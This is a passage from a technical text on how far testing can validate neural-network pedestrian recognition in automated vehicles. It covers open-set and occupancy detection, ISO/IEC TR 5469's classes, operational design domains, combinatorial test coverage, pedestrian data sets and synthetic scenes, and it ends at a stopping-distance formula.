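The shares assigned to the classes always add up to 100%. If the raw scores are 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and −1 for car, the pedestrian share is 71%. If the object resembles none of these and the scores drop to −6, −7 and −9, the pedestrian share is still 71%, because the shares depend only on the differences between the scores. Abrecht and colleagues warn that these values are not probabilities of being correct, since the formula assumes a closed world with a fixed set of classes.

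An open-set method lets the network assign an object to none of its classes, for example when every raw score is below a minimum or the object is too far from the training examples. (A later section covers the related monitors that reject whole images as unfamiliar.) Testers usually leave some classes, such as scooters or wheelchairs, out of training and measure how often the network rejects them. Nobody knows how well that rate carries over to objects the testers did not think of. The network also can't reject an object it hasn't detected, so an open-set method doesn't help when the detector treats a person as background.

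Class-independent detection avoids the naming problem by detecting only whether something is there. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one is occupied. This gives testers a much better decision rule, because they can check whether a space is occupied without defining a pedestrian. It also has clear safety value, since the San Francisco taxi braked for occupied space when it had lost track of the pedestrian. But steam and drifting leaves occupy space too, so the car still needs some information about what an object is to decide whether to brake and to predict where the object will go.

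Occupancy scores can hide missed people even more than average recall does. A grid of 0.4-metre cells covering 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres has 640,000 cells. A standing adult takes up perhaps 20 of them, or 0.003%. *SemanticKITTI* reported an early example from a related task, in which networks had to fill in a partly scanned scene and label each cell. The best method had an intersection over union of 51% for occupied space and 62% for road, but 0% for people and cyclists. Networks have changed a lot since 2019, but an average over cells still gives people very little weight.

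Detectors prompted with free text have no fixed list of object classes until someone uses them. The network converts a written phrase and each region of the image into lists of numbers, and reports the regions whose numbers are close to those of the phrase. An engineer can therefore add "person on an electric scooter" without retraining the network, but the wording becomes part of the safety function. The detector may find different people when prompted with "pedestrian", "person" or "someone walking", so a test result for one phrase does not automatically apply to another.

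A short phrase also does not settle borderline cases. *SearchAD*'s definition of a wheelchair includes an empty one on the pavement and excludes walking frames, pushchairs and shopping trolleys. Testers would need images of all of these to find out which ones a detector labels as wheelchairs. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* addresses this problem with several cooperating AI agents that make image labels follow detailed written rules such as Waymo's. This could make a text-prompted system more consistent, but testers would then have to check the agents as well as the detector.

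End-to-end driving networks turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. They may not output a list of detected objects, in which case testers cannot count missed pedestrians. The commands have a fixed format and range, but testers have no rule for deciding which commands are correct, since slowing down, stopping and steering around a person can all be acceptable. Comparing the network's path with a human driver's would penalise some safe choices, and a network could match the human on an empty road even if it could not detect pedestrians.

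Testers can still put the whole system through simulated or staged encounters and record whether it hits anyone. This measures what matters most, but a car may pass safely because it detected the pedestrian or because it was driving slowly for another reason. Some developers therefore train the network to produce an object list alongside the path. The list helps with diagnosis, but a pedestrian's presence on it does not prove that the network used the detection to plan the path. Without such a list, crash investigators could see when the car braked, but they could not draw up a table of how the system's classifications changed, like the one from Tempe.

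## Whether the two conditions decide what can be validated

Pedestrian recognition on city streets has neither a bounded input domain nor outputs fully fixed in advance. One argument concludes that no amount of testing can validate such a function:

1. Validation needs a criterion of correct behaviour.
2. A criterion of correct behaviour needs outputs fixed in advance.
3. Test results carry over only to situations that the tests represent.
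4. Engineers can show that tests represent real use only if they know how the input domain varies.
5. Testing alone therefore cannot validate a function that lacks either condition.

The conclusion applies only to testing, so a developer could still build a safety case with other evidence, such as limits on where the car may drive. Under this conclusion, the two conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a function could meet both and still be impossible to validate in practice.

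The table gives a driving function for each combination of the conditions, with the evidence that testers can collect.

| | Outputs fixed in advance | Outputs not fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs bounded** | Detecting a dry road from tyre noise: tests of listed tyres and surfaces, with each answer checked against the road | Choosing a path to a space in a closed, empty garage: simulated runs from a fine grid of starting points, with a record of any contact |
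| **Inputs not bounded** | Recognising one country's traffic signs on public roads: answers on randomly chosen roads, compared with the authority's records | Recognising pedestrians on city streets: scores under one set of labelling rules, staged encounters and records of real driving |

If the argument is right, testing can validate only the tyre-noise function. But the garage and traffic-sign functions each lack just one condition, and testers can still collect useful evidence about both, which is a reason to examine each premise separately.

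### Criteria that need no list of answers

The first premise is hard to dispute, because without a criterion, a test result can't be judged a pass or a fail. The second is too strong, since a criterion can apply to the outcome of the car's behaviour instead of to each output. In the garage, a tester can see that the car scraped a pillar without deciding beforehand which path is correct.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) makes a distinction that also counts against the second premise. Ladkin calls a subject area precise to the extent that questions about it have definite real-world answers, and vague to the extent that they do not. He argues that neural networks build vague models, but that a vague model can still be accurate. His example is a network that classifies magnetic resonance scans as normal or anomalous. No written rule separates the two, but expert judgement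 and patients' later outcomes can show how often the network is right.

Much of this also applies to pedestrians. Almost anyone shown an adult walking 20 metres ahead would call that person a pedestrian, so testers can measure accuracy on such cases without a formal definition. They cannot do so where competent people disagree, because there is no agreed answer to compare with. Ladkin also suggests that a scan network may be most useful for directing a doctor's attention to certain areas. An automated driving system, however, acts on its answers without a person reviewing them first.

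The second premise therefore needs rewording. Validation requires people to agree on a verdict, but they can agree after seeing what the function did.

### The semantic gap

Even with agreement on individual cases, engineers still have to write requirements. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for development in which "normal conditions for a complete specification of intended functionality are not present". The gap is between what a system should do and what engineers can specify.

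For example, people expect a car to take care around children. To turn this into a requirement, engineers must decide who counts as a pedestrian, how close a pedestrian must be before the detector has to report them, and how much of the body must be visible. Suppose they require the detector to report every person within 50 metres who is at least half visible. Testers can then mark its outputs correct or incorrect. But a child who is 60% hidden by a parked car falls outside the requirement, so a detector that never reports such children can pass.

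The gap affects the first premise because validation needs the public's expectation as its criterion, and nobody has fully written that expectation down. It affects the second because engineers specify fixed outputs to try to capture that expectation. To check whether they succeeded, someone has to compare the requirement itself with accidents, traffic law and what people consider careful driving.

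Burton (2023), in *The Path to Safe Machine Learning for Automotive Applications*, argues that ambiguous tasks widen the gap because they make it hard to define a safe response for every situation and an acceptable level of remaining risk. Relying on training data adds to the problem. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, also blame growing automation in an open context, which makes systems more complex and safety arguments less certain. A better labelling guide would therefore close only part of the gap.

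### What a test result represents

The third premise holds for all software, but it limits conclusions about neural networks more. The four-second rule in SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, is a single comparison in ordinary code, so a few tests just above and below the threshold can represent thousands of other values.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions (reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), explains why this shortcut rarely works for learned functions. In conventional software, the structure of the code partly matches the structure of the problem, which makes testing efficient. Most data-driven AI lacks this match. For example, testers cannot identify the part of a pedestrian detector that handles umbrellas, so when the detector passes a test with an umbrella, they cannot tell from the program which other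 images it would also handle correctly.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because random sampling can make tests representative without a list of situations. A pollster who draws voters at random can estimate a party's support without knowing all the reasons people vote for it. In the same way, a developer could choose random stretches of a fleet's recordings and have people mark every pedestrian. If they find 10,000 encounters and the software missed 20 of those pedestrians, its miss rate is about 0.2%. The estimate includes wheelchair users, people in costumes and anyone else in the recordings, roughly in proportion to how often the fleet meets them. (The developer must not use the same detector to find the encounters, or the sample will leave out the people it missed.)

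This estimate applies to future driving only if the traffic stays the same. TR 5469 describes two ways in which this assumption can fail:

- Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example with the seasons or after the installation of a new sensor.
- Concept drift is a change in which output is right for a given input. If a city raises a speed limit, for example, a detection distance that used to be sufficient may become too short.

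The software must also stay the same. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect how well a network handles others. If a developer retrains a detector on more examples of wheelchair users, the miss rate measured for children before retraining may no longer hold.

Rare events are a further difficulty. If one encounter in a million is of a certain kind, a random sample of 100,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. Supporting a claim of a very low failure rate takes far more driving than most people expect, as a later section calculates. Ladkin adds that statistical evaluation of safety-related software was still controversial in 2024.

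These replies limit what sampling can show, but they do not establish the fourth premise. Sampling can support a claim about common failures over a limited period without anyone listing the situations. It still requires a criterion, because people must decide who counts as a pedestrian in each recording.

### The comparison with human drivers

Demanding more of software than of human drivers can seem inconsistent. Authorities license people without a list of the situations they will face, and an examiner may watch a learner for less than an hour before permitting that person to drive in almost any city in the country.

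But the examiner relies on knowing a lot about people. The learner has been recognising people since infancy, including those who are sitting, lying down or half hidden. An examiner who sees the learner stop for an adult can reasonably assume that the learner would stop for a child. A similar assumption about a network may be wrong. SMIRK, for example, was much worse at finding pedestrians at the edge of the image, which nobody would expect of a human driver with normal sight.

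Crash records from millions of licensed drivers also show roughly how safely someone with a licence is likely to drive, while a new detector has no such record. A software fault affects every car that runs the same version, unlike a driver's bad habit, which affects one car.

A driving licence lets someone drive but does not prove that they meet a strict safety target. New drivers get licences even though they crash more often than experienced ones, so society sometimes accepts drivers on limited evidence. Whether it should also accept software on limited evidence is a separate question from what tests can establish.

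### When the list is complete but too long

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that testing is feasible. SMIRK's developers had 4,928 scenarios. If they had added six more variables with ten values each, such as the height of the sun or the amount of dirt on the lens, they would have had about 4.9 billion. A simulator running a million scenarios a day would take more than 13 years to run them all.

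Engineers usually test a selection of combinations instead. The tyre-noise team let experts remove those that seemed unlikely to matter. Others choose at random. Ladkin quotes Nguyen and Jacklin (2010), who report that engineers verify neural networks for flight control with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many randomly chosen cases. Either way, engineers have to assume that the combinations they left out would not behave very differently from those they tested.

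A bounded domain still helps because engineers can state which combinations they skipped, and an independent reviewer can ask them to cover some of those. In an open context, neither the engineers nor the reviewer can name everything that is missing.

### How much of each condition is enough

Both conditions are matters of degree, and even a small gap in coverage can leave the overall miss rate uncertain. Suppose a developer's list of driving conditions covers 99.9% of encounters with pedestrians, and tests show that the detector misses 0.01% of pedestrians in those conditions. Its performance in the remaining 0.1% of encounters is unknown. The overall miss rate is about 0.01% if the detector finds every pedestrian in those encounters, but about 0.11%, or eleven times as high, if it finds none.

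The unlisted situations could therefore cause most of the misses even though they are very rare. If they made up only 0.001% of encounters, the overall miss rate could not exceed about 0.011%, so the gap in the list would hardly matter.

Random sampling can help estimate this remainder, because engineers can count the sampled encounters that do not fit the list. The list lets them stage rare conditions that would seldom appear in a random sample, so the two methods work better together than either does alone.

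Outputs can also be more or less fixed. If two trained annotators disagree about 1% of the possible pedestrians in a test set, the measured miss rate could change by up to about one percentage point depending on whose labels the testers use. That matters little for a claim that the detector finds 90% of pedestrians, but a claim of 99.9% would have no clear meaning unless the developer first settled the disputed cases or openly excluded them.

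TR 5469 suggests that developers can pursue completeness through an extremely detailed specification, wide coverage of the environment (for example, in the training data), or both. But coverage can only partly replace a specification. Developers cannot settle whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian by collecting more street images, because somebody has to decide this before labelling the images.

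The original argument's conclusion is therefore too absolute. Whether tests can validate a function depends on how rare its unlisted situations and disputed answers are compared with the failure rate its developer claims. Developers of automated driving claim very low failure rates, so even small gaps in either condition matter.

### Three classes of AI technology

The standards organisations ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers know how to show it is safe. The "properties" in its definitions are qualities a safety function needs in a given use, such as resistance to disturbed inputs.

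- Class I covers technology that is "developed and reviewed using existing functional safety International Standards".
- Class II covers technology that "cannot be fully developed and reviewed using existing functional safety International Standards". Engineers can, however, still identify "additional complementary requirements, methods and techniques for development, design, verification and validation", enough "to achieve the necessary risk reduction".
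- Class III covers technology that "cannot be developed and reviewed using existing functional safety International Standards". For this class, it is "also not possible to satisfy the set of identified properties" through any "related methods and techniques".

One product can contain components from different classes. TR 5469 places the ordinary software libraries that run a neural network in Class I, but describes deep learning models as "more likely" to belong to Class II or III. It does not classify pedestrian recognition by name. A separate scale describes how a system uses AI, and pedestrian recognition in an ADS would fall at the highest level, A1, because the car acts on the result automatically.

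Developers can put together a suitable set of requirements for Class II at level A1, provided that the network does not keep learning while in use. For Class III, the document reported no known methods that would reduce the risk enough.

SMIRK's detector is a plausible candidate for Class II because its developers restricted it to a simple rural road and supported it with a detailed safety case. A city detector belongs in Class II only if its developer can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough. Assigning a class therefore requires already knowing whether the detector can be validated.

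The two conditions may also suit some designs better than others. Ladkin objects that TR 5469, in the wording he quotes, treats an AI component as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults. This description fits pedestrian recognition reasonably well, but it doesn't fit end-to-end driving networks, which control the vehicle directly and so would be poorly covered.

TR 5469 only gives guidance, although Ladkin notes that courts may still treat such documents as evidence of good practice. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will also set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards and Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples. The British standards body BSI describes the series as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine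 learning.

The successor, ISO 22440, was still unfinished in mid-2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in a public register of standards. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical products, still listed the standard as a draft in June.

### Driverless freight trains

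Railways are one case where developers have confined the validation problem to perception. Driverless metros have run for decades, including one in Paris since 1998, but their operators keep the public off the tracks. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) examined whether freight trains without staff could run on open track, where people can walk onto the rails.

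Their proposed design uses machine learning only for perception. Conventional signalling assigns each train its route, and the control software on board follows fixed rules, such as slowing down when the detector reports an obstacle. Assessors could certify these parts under existing European railway standards. Those standards include no method for verifying a trained network, so for obstacle detection Peleska and colleagues used two newer ones: ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous systems.

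They calculated that obstacle detection with cameras alone could achieve a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one dangerous failure in about 1,100 years of continuous running. The result applies only up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera systems on faster trains. The study was a thought experiment, and at the time no train of this kind had full certification for open track.

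The design has three detection units, each with two channels. The train carries on normally only if all three units agree that the track is clear. If the units fail independently and each misses one obstacle in 1,000, all three would miss the same obstacle only once in a billion. But if 1% of each unit's misses had a cause that affected every unit, such as fog, all three would miss about one obstacle in 100,000.

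Peleska and colleagues also addressed the problem behind the third premise. They proposed analysing the network's layers to sort possible images into groups that the network processes in the same way, then using these groups to plan statistical tests. The groups would give testers some of the structure that they can read directly in ordinary code.

In some ways, a freight train is an easier case than a city car. Its detector only has to determine whether something is on the track, so it does not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist. If the train stops for a false alarm, signalling holds back the train behind it. But the detector must detect objects much further away, because a train braking at 0.6 m/s² from 120 km/h needs more than 900 metres to stop.

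European railway experts were still cautious in 2026. iTeh's *Railway Applications* reproduces part of an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The draft lists four challenges that its authors were not confident anyone could solve with existing or emerging techniques:

- Training data may leave out situations that occur in practice.
- Testers cannot tell how much of a trained network their tests have covered.
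- Validation has to show that the network learned the correct function.
- Small changes to an input, including deliberate ones, can cause wrong answers.

The draft's explanation of why validation is hard also applies to pedestrian recognition. Machine learning is useful mainly because it can handle cases nobody specified beforehand, so engineers have no specification to check the results against in those cases.

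## The operational design domain and how fully it can be tested

In the tyre-noise project, most of the limits came from physics and the tyres on the market. In an operational design domain (ODD), the designer chooses the limits, such as which streets a vehicle will use, in what weather and at what speed. These limits help only if the vehicle stays within them.

### A short ODD for a city shuttle

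ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) published as a standard for writing ODDs, sorts operating conditions into three groups:

- Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as lanes, road surfaces, junctions and roadworks. Traffic lights and movable bridges also count as scenery.
- Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light and data connections.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

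An ODD can include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another condition. Its limits should be objective, so "rainfall up to 5 mm per hour" is better than "light rain". A short ODD for an imaginary city shuttle might look like this:

| Group | Included | Excluded | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | One mapped 4 km loop; asphalt or cobbles; lanes at least 2.8 m wide; junctions with traffic lights | Tunnels, roundabouts, roadworks | Cobbled streets only when dry |
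| Environmental conditions | Rain up to 5 mm per hour; daylight or working street lamps; mobile data connection | Snow, ice, visibility below 200 m | After dark, only streets with lamps on both sides |
| Dynamic elements | Shuttle speed up to 25 km/h; pedestrians, cyclists, cars, buses and trams | Street festivals and marches | Shuttle speed up to 15 km/h in rain |

ISO distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions the vehicle will actually meet where it is deployed. ISO acknowledges in the standard that in practice no ODD covers everything in the target domain.

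The shuttle's ODD does not mention electric scooters, for example, though the shuttle may still encounter someone riding one. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to treat such an omission. A restrictive ODD contains only what it lists, so the rider is outside it, while a permissive ODD contains everything it does not exclude, so the rider is inside it.

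### What the operator cannot limit

The operator can cap the shuttle's speed and keep it in the depot during heavy rain, but cannot control what people on the street wear, carry or do, which affects whether a detector finds them.

Carmakers acknowledge in their owner's manuals that pedestrian collision warnings have limits. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, collected these limits for 11 vehicles from the 2020 model year. One manual lists small children, people in wheelchairs or on skateboards, and people carrying luggage among the limits. Another lists umbrellas, groups of people and clothing similar in colour to the background. According to three manuals, the system detects only people between one and two metres tall.

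A carmaker can publish such a list because a driver is still responsible for noticing the child. If the driverless shuttle's ODD excluded pedestrians with umbrellas, the shuttle could hardly run in the rain, which the ODD allows.

Developers can instead narrow what they require of the detector. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* suggests limits such as a height of 50 to 250 cm, a distance of 3 to 50 metres and less than 50% of the body hidden. Such limits make the detector easier to test but leave out people such as the mostly hidden child in the earlier example. Developers therefore have to show that something else protects those people, such as a rule that the shuttle slows down beside parked vehicles.

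### From words to images

An ODD consists of words and numbers, but a camera-based detector receives images. The shuttle's ODD allows rain of 4 mm per hour at dusk. The camera's images in that rain also depend on drops on the lens, reflections from the wet road, oncoming headlamps and the exposure time. One line of the ODD therefore covers an enormous number of images without describing how they look.

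Inferring from an image whether the conditions were inside the ODD is also unreliable. Nobody can tell from a single frame whether rain is falling at 4 mm per hour, inside the ODD, or at 6 mm per hour, outside it. A tester with street images but no weather records therefore cannot be certain which images belong to the ODD.

Skoglund and colleagues address part of the problem by turning ISO 34503 into a machine-readable template. In their example, a lane must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres wide, and the software can reject a value outside that range. This prevents inconsistent definitions and helps engineers link each test to the conditions it covers. But the template describes a lane by its properties, so engineers cannot use it to determine which images show a lane.

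*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that process both images and text could match images to terms for road markings, signs, scenery, weather and similar conditions. It used 232 terms, with ten images for each. When given the whole list, GPT-4o named the right term for 40% of the images. The best method split the list among five specialised prompts and asked for reasoning steps, which raised GPT-4o's score to 73%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73% with this method, but only 69% on weather.

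Ünal and colleagues considered this score too low for a vehicle to rely on while driving, but high enough to be useful for checking routes and records beforehand. Newer models may do better. The test excluded pedestrians and other moving objects, the conditions that matter most here, so even a perfect score would not cover them.

### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Engineers usually write an ODD early in development, before they know which conditions matter. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the opposite direction and calculate the domain from recordings. Each recorded situation is a list of numbers, such as speed and altitude, and serves as an anchor point. A new situation x gets a score αᵢ(x) for its closeness to each anchor, from 1 at the anchor itself down towards 0 far away.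 The method combines these scores:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a situation scores 0.5 for one anchor, 0.4 for another and 0 for the rest, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The situation belongs to the domain if this score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-out recordings, for example so that about 10% of valid situations fall outside the domain. If they also have examples of situations that do not belong, the method shrinks the influence of nearby anchors until those examples score low enough.

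Christensen and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision avoidance, where they knew the true domain. More than 99% of the situations it accepted were inside that domain. But with the 10% setting, it accepted only 59% of the valid test situations for the system that advises on vertical manoeuvres, and 46% for the horizontal one. The recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. The method errs on the side of caution, but such an ODD might often keep a shuttle from driving in conditions it could handle.

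The method has two limits that matter for pedestrians. Christensen and colleagues point out that the derived domain covers conditions that were recorded often, whether or not they are safe. If a shuttle had often driven too fast past a school, a domain derived from its recordings would include driving too fast there. The engineers must also choose the numbers that describe a situation. If none of those numbers indicates whether pedestrians are carrying umbrellas, the derived domain cannot show that the recordings contained no pedestrians with umbrellas.

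### Smaller domains and generic obstacles

Another approach is to divide the domain into pieces small enough to test thoroughly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposed these "micro-ODDs" so that vehicles need not plan for the worst case everywhere. A following distance that is safe on ice, for example, would be needlessly long on a dry road. Within each piece, developers can try to prove that the vehicle behaves safely, assuming it has correctly identified which piece it is in.

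*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) uses micro-ODDs to plan tests of a shunting locomotive, which moves wagons around a rail yard. Schäfer and Cichon simulated one route through a yard in Munich, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route wherever the track layout changed, which gave four sections.

The tests used plain cubes instead of a list of possible obstacles. The cubes' edges ranged from 0.5 metres, the size of the smallest object that the locomotive must detect, to 3 metres, roughly the size of a freight wagon. The software under test grouped nearby lidar points into clusters and checked whether any cluster overlapped the space the locomotive needed, without classifying objects. The outcome measure was whether the locomotive stopped safely or crashed. Each of eight variations of the four sections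 was run without a cube and with each of six cube sizes, for a total of 56 runs.

The software had trouble with the large cubes. In the published results for cubes on its own track beyond the first switch, the locomotive stopped for those with edges of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. At 2 metres the test failed, and at 2.5 and 3 metres the software did not detect the cube at all, because its default settings failed to group the points of large objects. Testers who assumed that small objects were the hardest and tested only those would have missed this fault.

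The runs also exposed faults outside obstacle detection. The digital map had only 27 points for a 1.5 km route, so on curves the locomotive stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track. It detected a signal correctly but reported the wrong setting in its status message. On an empty track it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

Cubes avoid the problem of an incomplete obstacle list, but only for software that detects occupied space. A network trained to recognise pedestrians in images should ignore a cube, so cubes cannot test whether it detects people. Even for lidar, cubes are a rough substitute for the human body, because a person lying on the track is lower than the smallest cube and a standing adult is much taller than wide.

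### Counting the combinations

ISO 34503 requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse coverage, the share of a defined set of conditions that the tests have exercised. This share depends heavily on whether they count single conditions or combinations of conditions.

In the earlier traffic-sign example, Hawkins lists six features. Rain, fog and glare angle have four values each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. He requires data samples of every viable combination, so engineers can remove any that cannot occur.

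Even this short list requires a lot of data. The example starts with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. If all 1,728 combinations of conditions were viable, pairing each one with every sign class would give 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. The data also contained too few images of heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones.

None of the six features describes a pedestrian. If developers chose ten features, such as clothing, posture, luggage and background, and gave each four values, they would have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

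Pairwise testing reduces the number of test cases by requiring only that every pair of values from different features appear together in at least one case. Hawkins's six features have 183 such pairs. Each case covers 15 of them, one for each pair of features. At least 16 cases are needed, because rain and fog alone have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values and each case can contain only one of them.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations of a chosen size that appear in a data set. If a test set contained 150 of 183 valid pairs, its pairwise coverage would be 82%. Engineers must first divide continuous quantities such as rainfall into a few levels. If the "high" level includes both the heaviest downpours and milder rain, a test set can have full coverage without any images of the heaviest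 downpours.

Testing a detector requires more than one image per case. To be 95% confident that the miss rate in a given case is below 1%, testers need 299 independent images of that case without a miss, because a detector with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass that test about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The table shows how quickly the totals grow.

| What the tests must contain | Cases | Images at 299 per case |
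|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values, six features | At least 16 | At least 4,784 |
| Every combination of three values, six features | At least 64 | At least 19,136 |
| Every full combination, six features | 1,728 | 516,672 |
| Every full combination, ten features | 1,048,576 | About 314 million |

### When pairwise testing fails

Pairwise testing is based on the assumption that one value, or two together, are enough to cause a failure, which is often reasonable for ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of software failures. It describes the method as a good fit for neural networks that detect objects, but notes that the method can miss faults that occur only when more values coincide. Engineers therefore typically combine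 it with other methods, such as random sampling.

Perception systems often miss something only when several conditions occur together. A person in a dark coat is easy to see against a white wall and may still be visible against a dark hedge at noon, but may be missed against the same hedge at dusk. That failure depends on three conditions (a dark coat, a dark background and low light), or four if it happens only when a car also hides the person's legs.

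In Hawkins's list, rain, ambient light and obscuration have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. A set of 16 cases leaves at least 20 of them untested, possibly including heavy rain in the dark with half the sign hidden. Hawkins adds test images of combinations that experts consider especially hard, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. This partly addresses the gap by covering difficulties that the experts foresee.

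Pairwise testing also assumes that one example of a case represents the others, which is less safe for a network than for ordinary code. A network may detect one person in the rain and miss another whose coat differs slightly. Hoss and colleagues note that this brittleness makes it hard to argue that sampled scenarios cover the ODD well enough. They still see combinatorial testing as a possible way to keep the number of tests manageable.

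The average result of a pairwise test does not estimate the failure rate on the road either, because the test set does not contain conditions in the proportions found there. In a set of 16 cases, heavy rain must appear in exactly four, however rarely it falls.

To correct for this, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds probabilities to the ODD. Engineers state how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, for example that snow needs low temperatures. An algorithm then calculates how often each combination should occur, and testers draw their cases in those proportions. This works best for conditions with good records. Weather services can supply the frequency of heavy rain, but nobody keeps similar statistics on how many pedestrians carry a large box in front of them.

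A data set can also be representative without being complete. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), an aviation study, first checks that the data reflect the distribution of conditions and then that they include all relevant combinations. The order matters because data added to correct the distribution would change the mix of combinations. But adding rare combinations afterwards can distort the distribution. Testers can avoid this by keeping rare combinations in a separate set or by weighting the results.

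### What the pedestrian data sets contain

Public data sets used to cover only a small part of a typical ODD. Hsu reviewed eight pedestrian data sets published between 2010 and 2020, including CityPersons and EuroCity Persons. Three contained rain, and none contained snow or fog. Three contained pedestrians at night but did not label whether the headlamps were on low or high beam. Hsu relied on the published descriptions because no tool could sort the images by operating condition. The image-and-text models that Ünal and colleagues tested could eventually do this.

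Newer collections are larger and cover more kinds of vehicle. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, describe several of them:

- NVIDIA's Physical AI data set (2025) has about 1,700 hours of driving from Europe and North America in varied weather and light.
- TruckScenes (2025) is the first public set recorded from a truck. It has 747 scenes, mostly related to long-distance freight, with a few from cities.
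- TruckDrive (2026) adds 3,828 scenes from American highways, with sensors chosen for long range.

Other additions are more specific to pedestrians. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, lists STCrowd, which focuses on dense crowds, and the Zenseact Open Dataset, which has camera and lidar data from several regions.

More data does not always provide more usable test cases. When Kroth and colleagues wrote, the NVIDIA set had no object classes, so testers could not use it to count missed pedestrians without first labelling the pedestrians. Data sets also rarely record the exact weather. Kroth and colleagues suggest using a weather service to estimate it from the time and place of a recording, and taking the road layout from OpenStreetMap. They caution that the weather estimates come from models and may not match the actual conditions around the vehicle.

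They then compare the ODD a developer wants with the one the data set recorded, and plan new drives to fill the gaps. A planner can send the recording vehicle to a cobbled street or a tram crossing, or wait for a rainy forecast. But planners cannot arrange for particular people to appear and can only record those who happen to come by, which leaves gaps in the same conditions that the ODD could not limit.

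### Pedestrians made by computer

Synthetic images can fill some of these gaps. They were central to KI Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a German project with 28 partners that used pedestrian recognition as its main example. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance*, one group developed the recognition algorithms and another generated synthetic scenes for training and testing, including rare and difficult cases. Others built methods for checking the networks and combined the results into a safety argument. If a network could not always meet its requirements, the argument had to disclose the remaining risks.

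A parameterised scene is a 3D model in which engineers can change one property at a time. They choose a street and a human figure, then set a range for properties such as the person's position and direction, the height of the sun and how much of the person a parked car hides. Software renders an image for each combination of settings and labels it exactly. With 20 positions, 8 directions and 10 sun heights, one figure yields 1,600 images. If the detector finds the person at one setting and misses them at the next, the engineers can render more images in between to locate where detection fails.

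This kind of control is hard to achieve on a real street. Photographing the same child in the same pose under ten different lighting conditions would be difficult, and having a child step in front of a moving car would be too dangerous. But, like the simulators described earlier, the method covers only what someone has built into it.

Simulated scenes also differ from real ones in appearance and behaviour, and both differences affect tests. A rendered image may lack the noise, blur and glare of a real camera. *PCICF* notes that some pedestrian simulators do not aim for visual realism, which may hinder their use in verification. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) compares existing data sets and describes the behaviour in SYNTHIA, a synthetic city, as not human-like. It also finds few dangerous encounters in real recordings such as nuScenes.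 Testers who need dangerous situations therefore often have to accept unrealistic simulated people.

Engineers can measure part of the gap between real and synthetic images by testing a detector on both under the same conditions. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in real daylight, 2% in rendered daylight and 6% in rendered snow. The daylight results agree, but they do not test how well the software renders snow. The miss rate in real snow could be 6% or 20%, and measuring it requires real images of pedestrians in snow.

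## How a safe stop becomes an accuracy requirement for pedestrian recognition

Whether a detector may miss 2% of pedestrians or 6% depends partly on what happens after a miss. A car that misses a pedestrian in one camera frame and detects the person in the next loses only a few hundredths of a second, but if it misses the person for a full second, it may no longer be able to stop. Engineers therefore start with how much time the car has left to detect the pedestrian and stop.

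### From stopping distance to camera frames

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes take hold plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

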